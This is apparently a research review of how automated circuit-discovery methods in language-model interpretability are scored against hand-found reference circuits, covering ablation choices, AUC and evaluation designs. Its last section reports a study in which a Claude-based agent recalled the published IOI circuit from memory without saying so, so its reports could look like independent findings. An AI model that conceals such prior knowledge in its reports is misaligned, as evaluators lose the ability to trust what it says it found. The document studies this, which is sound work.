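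Two methods with the same AUC can also differ greatly in usefulness. ACDC's AUC on the greater-than task was 0.853. A method could get that score by ranking 223 reference edges above everything else and the remaining 39 at the bottom. Another could get it by ranking 4,801 edges outside the reference circuit first and all 262 reference edges right after them. The first method would be very useful, but the second method's top thousand edges would include no reference edges.

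Most of the AUC comes from circuits too large to be of interest. A greater-than circuit of 1,000 edges has a false-positive rate of at most about 3%, so about 97% of the horizontal axis represents larger circuits. Conmy and colleagues say that runs that kept more than 10% of the edges supply most of the points on their curves, and that they do not expect these runs to matter much for circuit discovery. Precision at the size of circuit a researcher would study would be more informative, but like any other overlap score, it would depend on the errors in the reference.

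### How the ranking of methods can change

In the worked example, a perfect method returns all 300 true edges, 200 of which are in the reference, so it scores 67%. The method in the fourth row of the table finds only two-thirds of the circuit but shares the reference's wrong edges. It scores 78%, so a researcher comparing the two scores would choose it over the perfect method.

The same reversal can happen with AUC, which is roughly the share of non-reference edges that the method ranks below a reference edge, averaged over all reference edges. A reference edge at the top of the ranking contributes 1, and one placed at random contributes 0.5 on average. If a perfect method put the reference's 200 right edges at the top and ranked its 100 wrong ones at random, its AUC would be about 0.83, while a copy of the reference would get 1.

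The gaps in Conmy and colleagues' comparisons are small enough that shared errors could explain them. On IOI, ACDC's AUC was 0.869, compared with 0.823 for subnetwork probing. That gap would disappear if 96 of the 1,041 reference edges, about 9%, were mistakes that ACDC ranked at the top and subnetwork probing ranked at random. On greater-than, where the AUCs were 0.853 and 0.806, about 25 of the 262 edges would be enough. The published scores cannot rule this out, but nobody has shown that the references contain such mistakes or that ACDC shares more of them than subnetwork probing, which used the same counterfactual prompts.

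Shared errors do not always distort a ranking. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparing two tests against an imperfect reference and found that the estimated difference between the tests was often only slightly biased. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely related to the reference's and the other's were not. Comparing two versions of EAP on a patching-based reference is therefore relatively safe, because both probably share its errors to a similar degree.

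Comparing a patching method with one that works differently is riskier. Seth and colleagues did this when they tested whether six methods recover the correct circuit for "a behavior whose mechanism is already known". The EAP methods matched far more of the published heads than CD-T did. The reference left out the MLPs that CD-T favoured, but even if it had included them, such a gap could reflect either the methods' accuracy or their similarity to the hand analysis.

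## Whether scores depend on using the same ablation as the reference

One way to separate a method's accuracy from its similarity to the hand analysis is to change something they share, most easily the ablation, and score the method again. If ACDC matches the published circuits because both have found the mechanism, it should still match them when it uses a different ablation. If it matches because both replace signals with values from counterfactual prompts, its score should fall.

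Conmy and colleagues reran most of their tests with zero ablation, keeping the same reference circuits. The table gives AUCs for edges. For both methods, the objective was to keep KL divergence low on the language tasks and to stay close to the correct output on the two compiled Tracr models.

| Task | ACDC, resample | ACDC, zero | Subnetwork probing, resample | Subnetwork probing, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
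| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
| Share of x's (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |

Switching from other prompts' values to zero ablation lowers ACDC's score on all three language tasks and raises it to a perfect 1 on both compiled models. Subnetwork probing's scores move in the same directions. The hand analyses of the language tasks relied mainly on values from other prompts, while the references for the compiled models list the connections those models need under zero ablation. On all five tasks, both methods score higher when their ablation matches the one behind the reference.

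The size of the drop varies by task. ACDC's score falls almost to chance on IOI but by less than 0.08 on docstring. When heads and MLPs are scored instead of edges, the score drops similarly on IOI (0.880 to 0.458) but hardly changes on greater-than (0.890 to 0.887). With zero ablation, ACDC still finds the greater-than components about as well as before, and its errors are mostly in the connections between them.

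A method can score far below 0.5 without ranking the edges backwards, because Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve by the least favourable route, which gives no credit for circuits between the settings they tried. For example, the reference for list reversal has 15 edges. A method that found three of them without any wrong ones, and found nothing more until it kept the whole graph, would score 0.200.

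They also tested HISP (head importance score for pruning), which ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. Of its 16 AUCs, 14 are the same to three decimals under both ablations, but this is poor evidence that agreement holds when the ablation changes. HISP's formula multiplies the gradient by the change in activation for resampling and by the activation itself for zeroing, which should usually give different rankings, so the ablation setting probably had little or no effect on those runs.

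### Two answer keys for one compiled model

Miller and colleagues explain why the compiled models show the opposite result, using the model that reports what share of the tokens so far are x's. It has two layers with one attention head each, but the first head and the last MLP do nothing. That leaves the input, the first MLP, the second layer's head and the output. The input connects directly to the head, and the program's source code shows that the head uses only the position of each token from this connection.

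If a search resamples this edge, it replaces the edge's signal with the signal from another list, which has different tokens in the same positions. The part of the signal that the head uses stays the same, so the output does too, and the search deletes the edge. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the head can no longer tell which tokens came earlier. The output is then wrong, and the search keeps the edge.

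Conmy and colleagues' reference includes the edge, so a search that used resampling was penalized for missing an edge it could not detect. Miller and colleagues made a second reference containing only the edges that the model needs under resampling. ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP all recovered it perfectly, and the same happened with list reversal. Besides changing the reference, Miller and colleagues made subnetwork probing and HISP ablate edges instead of whole components, as ACDC already did.

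The table combines the two papers' results for ACDC, with the share-of-x's model first and list reversal second.

| ACDC's ablation | Key of edges needed under zero ablation | Key of edges needed under resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 0.679, 0.200 | Perfect on both |
| Zero | 1.000, 1.000 | Not reported |

Miller and colleagues' explanation does not fit neatly with Conmy and colleagues' statement that they randomised the position signals in their counterfactuals. If they did, resampling should have scrambled the positions as well, and ACDC should have found the edge. Perhaps they did not randomise the positions in the runs behind the AUCs. Either way, Miller and colleagues' own runs support the explanation, because their searches left the edge out, as it predicts.

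Miller and colleagues argue from this case that the ablation helps determine which circuit is correct. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. They warn that overlap with a reference circuit can mislead when the reference was found using a different ablation.

Matching the ablations can hide errors that the method and the reference share. In this model, researchers know the true mechanism from the source code, which shows that the head needs the positions. A circuit without that connection does not fully explain how the model computes its answer, yet a method that leaves it out scores 100% against the resampling key. A mismatched key would lower the method's score for missing the connection, even though the method cannot detect it.

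### Zero ablation as a worse tool

Scores may also fall on the language tasks because zero ablation finds worse circuits in trained models, whatever ablation the reference came from. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats the usual reason for expecting this, which is that zero is an arbitrary value. But the Tracr compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so in compiled models zero mostly does mean that no component has written anything there. Zero ablation could therefore work on compiled models and fail on trained ones.

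Some of Conmy and colleagues' other results support this. On docstring, at the same threshold and with logit difference as the metric, ACDC kept 177 edges with zero ablation and 98 with resampling. The larger circuit performed much worse, with the correct argument's logit averaging 2.9 below that of the strongest wrong argument, compared with 0.32 above in the smaller circuit. This comparison does not use the reference circuit, though it still depends on an ablation.

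The induction results point the other way. In the small two-layer model, ACDC found the two induction heads and the previous-token head identified in an earlier hand analysis, whichever ablation it used, at the same threshold. All three algorithms' circuits were also generally closer to the full model with zero ablation than with resampling. Conmy and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suggest that zeroing does more damage to components that work against the right answer.

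Circuits in GPT-2 small can also work under zero ablation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two IOI circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each preferred the right name on every prompt with all other edges set to zero. The circuits share only 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance. The search penalised reusing edges, so two ordinary runs would probably overlap more. But if several circuits work under zero ablation, ACDC's score of 0.539 on IOI could come from a working circuit other than the published one.

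Mean ablation can break circuits too, even though a mean is not arbitrary in the way that zero is. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports docstring circuits that were found with counterfactual values and then tested with averages. Accuracy fell to zero for a circuit in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still got 92%. Circuits that survived a change of ablation generally kept most of the model's edges. These tests used finished circuits, so they show that circuits depend on their ablation but not how a new search with averages would score.

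Conmy and colleagues changed only the algorithm's ablation in their tests on trained models, so their tables don't distinguish between the two explanations. If zero ablation is a bad tool, ACDC with zeros should score badly against any reference, but if the match between ablations matters, it should score well against a reference that people had found with zeros. Those tests included no such reference.

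Switching ACDC's metric to the task's own score also lowered its results, by 0.28 on IOI and 0.39 on greater-than, while switching to zero ablation lowered them by 0.33 and 0.15. ACDC is fragile in general, so a large drop after one change is weaker evidence about that change than it would be for a stable method.

The tables support two narrower conclusions. First, ACDC's high score on IOI depends on the choice of ablation, and with zero ablation the result would have been close to failure. Second, the scores for the docstring edges and the greater-than components mostly hold up under zero ablation, so those references cannot be mere records of what resampling finds. The docstring score is less impressive than it looks, though, because AUC can be high despite many false positives when reference edges are rare.

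### Changing the prompts and the scoring method

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompts but kept the ablation the same. They ran ACDC on a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of random tokens, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and must predict the next token. They tested five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts differed only in how common their tokens were in the training data. For each model, they used three separate sets of prompts for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

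In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385 on average, and circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much, at 0.366. In the smallest model, the figures were 0.795 and 0.763. The circuits still worked about equally well on each other's prompts, with a circuit keeping on average 99% to 102% of its accuracy on another set from the same band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed nearly as well as the full circuit.

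Such tests might miss real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on a cue. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two jobs. Circuits for different jobs had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same job, and the edges specific to one job did not help with the other.

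These results make overlap scores hard to interpret. A low score may mean only that an algorithm chose different edges from a set that would work equally well. Shared prompts and patching also do not guarantee a high score. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the same prompts with the same counterfactuals as ACDC, and its circuits overlapped with ACDC's of the same size by 0.28 to 0.60. EAP-IG's circuits were also much less accurate, at 2% in the largest model compared with 88% for ACDC's.

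The study also shows that a result that changes with the ablation is hard to interpret. With resampling, band-specific edges helped slightly more on their own band than on others, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. With zero ablation this advantage nearly vanished, and Bayat Makou and colleagues take it to be an artefact of resampling. But zeroing left the circuits in the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so an advantage had little room to appear. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 0.048 to 0.069, though not statistically significant, which gives little support to the artefact explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious about a second task, subject–verb agreement, where they say that a result that is significant under one ablation and not another does not prove that the two disagree.

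In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much EAP-IG's circuits change when researchers vary the data or the settings. They tested the IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one test they bootstrapped the original prompts, drawing new datasets from them with replacement. In others they generated fresh prompts or paraphrased the old ones. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

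| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Average circuit error | Overlap, IOI in GPT-2 small | Error, IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% | 0.67 | 11% |
| Fresh prompts | 0.790 | 30% | 0.88 | 3% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% | 0.89 | 1% |

They also changed the intervention and the scoring method. On IOI in GPT-2 small, replacing counterfactual values with averages produced the same 20-edge circuit. Taking a separate average for each token position kept 18 of those edges. Changing how the method computes its gradients had a much larger effect. Plain EAP returned 12 edges, nine of them among the 20. A version of EAP-IG that interpolates between internal activations instead of inputs returned five, one of them among the 20.

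In this case, agreement survived a change from resampling to averages, which gives some support to trusting recovery. But both replacement values preserve whatever is constant across the prompts, so the change doesn't test the most worrying shared assumption. Méloux and colleagues list no IOI circuit for zero ablation in GPT-2 small, possibly because their procedure rejects a circuit if the 2,000 highest-scoring edges contain no path from input to output. Their circuits are also tiny. Twenty edges is about 2% of the size of the IOI reference, and for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small most settings returned a single edge.

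Templates may matter more than the choice of individual prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and therefore searches for a circuit on each template separately. ACDC's IOI test used only one of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, so the model may not need some of the heads ACDC missed on that template. If so, the comparison understates ACDC's accuracy on it.

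### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes the reference and the algorithm together on a trained model. A crossed design would. Researchers would analyse one behaviour in one model by hand under each combination of two ablations and two sets of templates, run the algorithm in the same four conditions, and score each of its circuits against each reference. Of the 16 scores, four would compare circuits from the same condition, four from conditions that differ only in ablation, four from conditions that differ only in templates, and four from conditions that differ in both.

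| View | Matched conditions | Mismatched conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery is good evidence of the mechanism | High | Nearly as high |
| Agreement comes from shared assumptions | High | Much lower |
| Faithfulness is the better standard | Overlap may be high or low | Overlap may fall while the circuits still reproduce the model |
| Zero ablation is a worse tool | High with resampling, low with zeros | Low wherever either side used zeros |

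To test the third row, the researchers would also have to measure every circuit's faithfulness under both ablations. If circuits with low overlap were as faithful as those with high overlap, a low overlap score would be weak evidence that an algorithm had failed.

The design also needs to measure how much circuits differ between teams using the same prompts and ablation, since two teams could disagree just as repeated ACDC runs do. If two hand analyses in the same condition shared 70% of their edges, a 65% overlap between conditions would be very weak evidence that the condition mattered. Each condition would need at least two independent analyses, or eight in all, and the later teams should not see the earlier circuits.

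Miller and colleagues would expect the mismatched scores to fall, because they hold that the two ablations define different tasks and that both references can be correct. Comparing the edges in the two references would help interpret a fall. If the second reference contained everything in the first plus some connections that carry constant information, as in the compiled model, the first would be correct but incomplete. If the two disagreed about which heads choose between the names, at least one would be wrong about the part common to both tasks.

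Zero ablation should not be the only second ablation, or the doubt about it would apply again. Replacing activations with their averages over ordinary text would be a useful alternative, because it would remove information that every IOI prompt shares, such as the fact that a name comes next, while keeping the replacement values closer than zero to those the model normally produces.

No published study appears to have run this experiment on a trained language model. Miller and colleagues came closest, using the compiled models. Their results and those of Conmy and colleagues together cover three of the four combinations of ablation and reference circuit, but those circuits came from known programs and were not found by hand. Seth and colleagues call IOI the most-replicated task in circuit discovery, but both they and *S^3martCirc* score against the original hand-found circuit. The docstring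 model has only 1,377 edges, so starting with it would take less compute than starting with GPT-2 small.

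## What checks that drop a shared assumption have found

Nobody has run the crossed experiment, but other studies have dropped one shared choice at a time, sometimes only to get a faster method. Each can serve as a partial check on a hand-found circuit. Its value depends on which choice it drops (patching, the counterfactual prompts or the templates) and on whether the researchers then judged their result against a circuit found by patching.

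### Tracing why a head attends where it does

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit from a single run of the model on one prompt, without patching or counterfactual prompts. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that write directly towards the correct answer and works backward. For each attention head it reaches, it looks for the earlier components that made the head attend to a particular token.

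A head gives every pair of positions a score, and these scores determine where it attends. If x_d is the residual-stream vector at the position where the head writes, and x_s is the vector at a position it could attend to, the score is

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ σₖ (x_dᵀ uₖ)(vₖᵀ x_s)

Here Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Its singular value decomposition splits it into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, with strengths σₖ. The score is high when x_d points along some uₖ and x_s points along the matching vₖ. Since x_d is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, researchers can calculate how much each component contributes along each direction. Franco and colleagues call each of these contributions a signal.

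ACC++ estimates each signal's effect on the attention weight, then removes signals, starting with the largest estimated effect, until the weight falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head could attend to, or 0.125 for 20 tokens. The removed signals become the circuit's edges, and ACC++ then searches the components that produced them.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average trace had 85 nodes and 154 edges. The nodes can include MLPs and token embeddings, so their number isn't comparable with the 26 heads in the published circuit. Franco and colleagues measured precision and recall against the published circuits and report high overlap with these circuits and with the output of patching-based methods.

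This agreement is better evidence than ACDC's. ACC++ works from the model's weights, as the copy scores for the name movers did, and never uses the ABC prompts, so a flaw in those prompts cannot explain why both methods picked out the same heads. But the validation still compares ACC++'s results with a circuit found by patching, so any real component that ACC++ found and patching missed would count as a false positive.

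ACC++ only follows attention weights above the threshold, so it misses heads that spread their attention thinly. The earlier *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), which also traced IOI in GPT-2 small, had a similar restriction and mostly followed heads that attend to one token. ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal.

Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every prompt the model got right, across 15 wordings and both name orders, then grouped the circuits by the signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into one group for ABBA prompts and another for BABA prompts, a difference that the reference circuit leaves out. The two groups shared many signals, but name mover 9.9 received very different ones at the same token.

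On the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". This fits 8.6's published role as an S-inhibition head, because attention weights sum to 1, so more attention to "Kelly" leaves less for "Jack". In the ABBA order, the indirect object comes first, so this feature cannot identify it, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

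The labels are only suggestive, because a language model both wrote and judged them, and 63% of the GPT-2 small signals passed a test against random text. But the split between the two groups does not depend on the labels. The two circuits would look nearly the same under an overlap score that counts heads.

Sparse autoencoders, another patching-free tool, point to a related gap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied such networks to the IOI circuit's position signal, which Wang and colleagues had described as marking where the repeated name first occurs. The features suggested that the signal depends on whether that name comes before or after the word "and". Patching with ABC prompts could not have revealed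 this, because those prompts keep the "and". However, the paper returned to noising to confirm the idea, in one experiment taking replacement values from prompts that had "alongside" in place of "and".

### Following what the heads move

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also work backward from the output in a single run, but they trace the content that heads copy and take the attention weights as given. Their method keeps a component's contribution to a residual-stream vector if it is close enough to the total. For a total y and a contribution z, the closeness is

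proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 2) and (1, 0). The first contribution has a proximity of 6 − 1 = 5 and the second 6 − 5 = 1, so the method gives them 5/6 and 1/6 of the importance. It keeps every connection whose share exceeds a threshold. Analysing 50 IOI prompts took five seconds, compared with the eight minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC.

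The resulting routes for IOI consisted largely of the published heads, but also included several heads that were active on nearly every prompt and are not in the reference. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head was active on ABC-style prompts. Comparing matched prompts would be expected to miss these heads. The model uses them when it completes an IOI sentence, but the reference omits them because the model also uses them when no name repeats.

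The subtraction also removed the previous-token heads, even though they belong to the published circuit. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads are not specific to IOI. This is right in the sense that the heads are active on both prompts. But their comparison measures only whether a head is active, and a head can be equally active on both prompts while passing on different information. On an IOI prompt, the previous-token heads pass on the name that will later repeat. Path patching can detect this difference, so the two results are compatible.

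The same point weakens their criticism of the greater-than circuit. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had used prompts with a year ending in 01 as the counterfactual. Ferrando and Voita found that the greater-than heads were just as active on these prompts, and became less important only when the year ended in 00. They argue that a year ending in 01 still requires the model to compare numbers, because 00 would be a wrong answer. They take the drop in importance as a sign that patching results depend on an arbitrary choice of template. The result shows that the choice of counterfactual matters, but not that the published heads are wrong, since a head that reads the year will do so whether it ends in 01 or 17.

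### Contextual decomposition and dictionary features

In Seth and colleagues' comparison, the top IOI components found by contextual decomposition (CD-T) included none of the published heads. CD-T did much better in its original tests. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUC of 97% for attention heads on IOI, greater-than and docstring, higher than ACDC's or EAP's. CD-T scores a head by comparing the size of the relevant part of its output, β, with that of the irrelevant part, γ, once both have reached a later component.

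CD-T requires a choice about what counts as relevant. For IOI, Hsu and colleagues set γ to the head's average output on ABC prompts and β to the deviation from that average. CD-T therefore doesn't use patching to measure importance, but it still depends on counterfactual prompts. Like patching with those prompts, it misses heads whose output is the same on both kinds of prompt, because their β is zero. It also uses ablation in its final step, when it removes heads one at a time and keeps each removal that improves performance.

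The docstring result illustrates the problem, because Hsu and colleagues' reference circuit includes heads 0.2 and 0.4, the two that the main patching experiments could not detect. Like those experiments, CD-T used prompts that changed only the argument names, in its case to compute averages, and neither head appears in the circuit that Hsu and colleagues list for it. (The list gives head 1.4 twice, so one entry could be a misprint for another head.) CD-T did find all three heads that Heimersheim and Janiak had added to their original circuit to improve it.

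For IOI, Hsu and colleagues also traced the circuit step by step, choosing the token positions partly by following the published analysis. The trace found all the name movers and negative name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and three of the four induction heads. It found head 5.10, which is not in the published circuit, instead of induction head 6.9. Head 3.0 mostly obscured the other duplicate-token heads. Hsu and colleagues call the agreement "significant but not perfect". The match for the main classes is encouraging, though the trace was not blind and used the ABC averages.

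The CD-T paper's answer key also contains a mistake. Its appendix lists the 26 published IOI heads, but gives head 11.0 where Wang and colleagues have the negative name mover 11.10. CD-T found 11.10, so if the code contains the same mistake, the scoring counted a correct head as an error.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, drop more of the shared assumptions than the other patching-free methods. They train sparse autoencoders on the output of every layer, so that the units of a circuit are learned features instead of whole heads, and then calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one. They treat attention patterns as constants and approximate each MLP as linear around its current input, which introduces errors that patching does not have. But they study a small transformer that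 predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, so their work does not test any published language-model circuits.

### Predicting behaviour on new prompts

A circuit that correctly explains a model should predict the model's behavior on inputs not used to find the circuit. The duplicated-name test is the clearest example for IOI because it needs no ablation, counterfactual prompts or answer key. GPT-2 small made more errors when both names appeared twice, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. It preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23.

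The prediction got the direction of the effect right but not its size. A model that dropped every repeated name would have no name left and would have to guess, yet GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about three-quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens on these prompts. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that cannot arise on IOI or ABC prompts. Someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit, so the test gives little support to the list of 26 heads.

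In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the published circuit itself on such prompts. Their DoubleIO prompts add a sentence like "Mary was happy", and their TripleIO prompts add another mention of Mary. The table gives average logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind. The last column is for a larger circuit they found afterwards.

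| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Published circuit plus new paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On TripleIO prompts, where its supposed algorithm should fail, the published circuit does better than the full model, with a faithfulness of 259%. Nainani and colleagues traced this effect, which they call S2 hacking, to the ablation. The circuit includes paths into the duplicate-token heads from only one position, the second "John", and the test replaces the input from every other position with an average. The heads can therefore detect that John repeats but not that Mary does, so the circuit suppresses John every time.

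When both names in an IOI prompt repeat, head 8.6 gives the two repeated names about equal attention in the intact model, but clearly favours the second "John" in the isolated circuit. This effect, called S2 hacking, is invisible on ordinary IOI prompts because only John repeats. It means that the circuit's 87% faithfulness partly reflects information the researchers supplied when they chose which positions to leave intact. Geng and colleagues found a more general version of this problem, in which ablating a circuit's surroundings can favour the circuit unfairly.

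Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path-patching analysis on the new prompts. They found the same heads in the same roles, and no new heads with a substantial effect. The only additions were ten edges for each extra mention of Mary, which gave the duplicate-token and previous-token heads access to those positions. The enlarged circuits reproduced 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference.

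The list of heads held up when the prompts changed, but the claim about which positions feed them did not. This is useful support for the list, though the new analysis began from the published circuit and its prompts extend the original templates by a sentence or two. It also used path patching, so it could not have found a head that path patching misses.

### Searching for the inputs where a circuit fails

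Average scores can hide bad failures on particular prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases. They ran each of three published circuits on all one million pairings of 1,000 task prompts with 1,000 counterfactual prompts. Everything outside the circuit took its value from the counterfactual prompt, and they measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

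| Circuit | Average KL divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the averages are large. At a KL divergence of 5.15, the probability that the circuit gives to the model's favoured tokens is typically about 170 times lower than the model's (e^5.15 ≈ 172). On the greater-than task, it is about eight times lower.

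The failures occurred on ordinary inputs. Many of the worst IOI cases involved a romantic object, "kiss" or "necklace", and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same counterfactual, a function definition with an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the task prompt did not contain it. The greater-than circuit did better, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

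This test drops the assumption that the two prompts match closely. Earlier tests paired each IOI prompt with an ABC prompt that had the same object and place, while this one allowed any combination. If the ablated parts carry information about the object, replacing them with values from a sentence about a different object will change the circuit's output for reasons unrelated to the two names. The KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary. The IOI circuit could therefore do badly on this test and still be right about how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John".

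The results are evidence against the stronger claim that the circuit explains how GPT-2 small completes these sentences. They also show how much the original tests depended on matched prompts, which kept the rest of the sentence constant so that the circuit did not have to account for changes in it.

Sampling limits what a worst-case search can guarantee, because rarer failures could be worse than the ones it finds. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that, with 1,282 independent samples, the value at the sample's 96th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. Their million pairs are not independent, because they come from only 1,000 prompts of each kind. The prompts also draw on short lists, such as the IOI set's eight objects.

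### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A reference circuit can also be tested against random ones. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. One test draws random circuits from the same model and measures how often the proposed circuit is more faithful than they are. If it is more faithful than at least a set share of them, say 80%, its faithfulness is unlikely to be due to chance.

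According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency, which requires the circuit alone to reproduce the behaviour, and necessity, which requires the behaviour to fail without the circuit. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, state a strict form of minimality, in which removing any single component must make the circuit match the model less well. Wang and colleagues' minimality test was looser because they could choose which other heads to remove along with the one under test.

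Hsu and colleagues applied the random-circuit test to CD-T's circuits. The circuits beat 80% of random ones, even when those contained up to about 60% of the model's nodes for IOI and greater-than and 80% for docstring. CD-T's IOI circuit contained only 0.4% of the nodes, counting each head separately at each position. This rules out luck, which was never the main worry about published circuits. The random circuits go through the same ablation as the proposed one, so a circuit that benefits from the ablation will still beat them. S2 hacking, for example, would help the IOI circuit here as much as in any other faithfulness test.

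Researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It swaps signals both inside and outside the circuit for their values on other prompts, wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference, and checks whether the model still does the task. The test can therefore expose a wrong account of what a head does as well as a wrong list of heads. But every swap is a resample ablation, so the test still assumes that the chosen prompts provide suitable replacement values.

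### Models with known circuits

Compiled models and specially trained ones remove the need for a hand-found reference, because researchers specify the circuit in advance. Tests on these models have exposed ACDC's blindness to position signals and the poor score of exact edge patching on Mueller and colleagues' trained IOI model. Measuring overlap with a patching-derived reference could have hidden both errors. Tiny networks allow a more thorough check, since researchers can test every possible circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and others (2025) did this and found several circuits that all met the usual criteria, along with several interpretations of them. Finding one faithful circuit in such a network therefore does not show that it is the only one.

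It is unclear how far these results carry over to a model like GPT-2 small. Compiled models are easier to analyse, partly because there is no reason for them to contain backup heads. A method that fails on them is flawed, but one that succeeds may still fail on a language model. Specially trained models are closer to natural ones because their weights come from gradient descent. However, people designed their circuits, and a naturally trained model may solve the task in some other way. Testing on known-answer models therefore avoids assuming that people analysed the model correctly, but it assumes that methods behave the same way on these models as on naturally trained ones.

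### Asking an AI agent to redo the analysis

A new analysis by someone who does not know the published answer would be a good test of a reference circuit. AI agents could make such tests easier, since they can run the same experiments as human analysts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's language model, and gave it six published circuits, including IOI in GPT-2 small. The agent could patch activations, view attention patterns and write its own prompts. It examined one component at a time and proposed a role for each. Claude then grouped the components by role, and a second language model, GPT-5, judged whether these explanations matched the published ones.

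The agent often agreed with the human analysts, though seldom perfectly. It did about as well as a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered in one step. Haklay and colleagues then examined the agreement between the agent and the analysts and found problems on both sides.

Some of the published explanations were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, a small language model, as a previous-token head. The agent did not consistently find that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring against the published label would have counted the agent's reasonable doubt as an error.

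The agent's model also knew much of the published circuit already. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any results, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It named all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads correctly, but it wrongly listed two heads as duplicate-token heads: 1.4, which is not in the circuit, and 2.2, which is a previous-token head. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the IOI paper's terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit.

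To see how much Claude relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones. Accuracy on IOI hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded about 70%, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that Claude did not rely on memory alone. The stable accuracy before the drop could mean that Claude was relying on memory, or that it could still detect the pattern despite the scrambled results.

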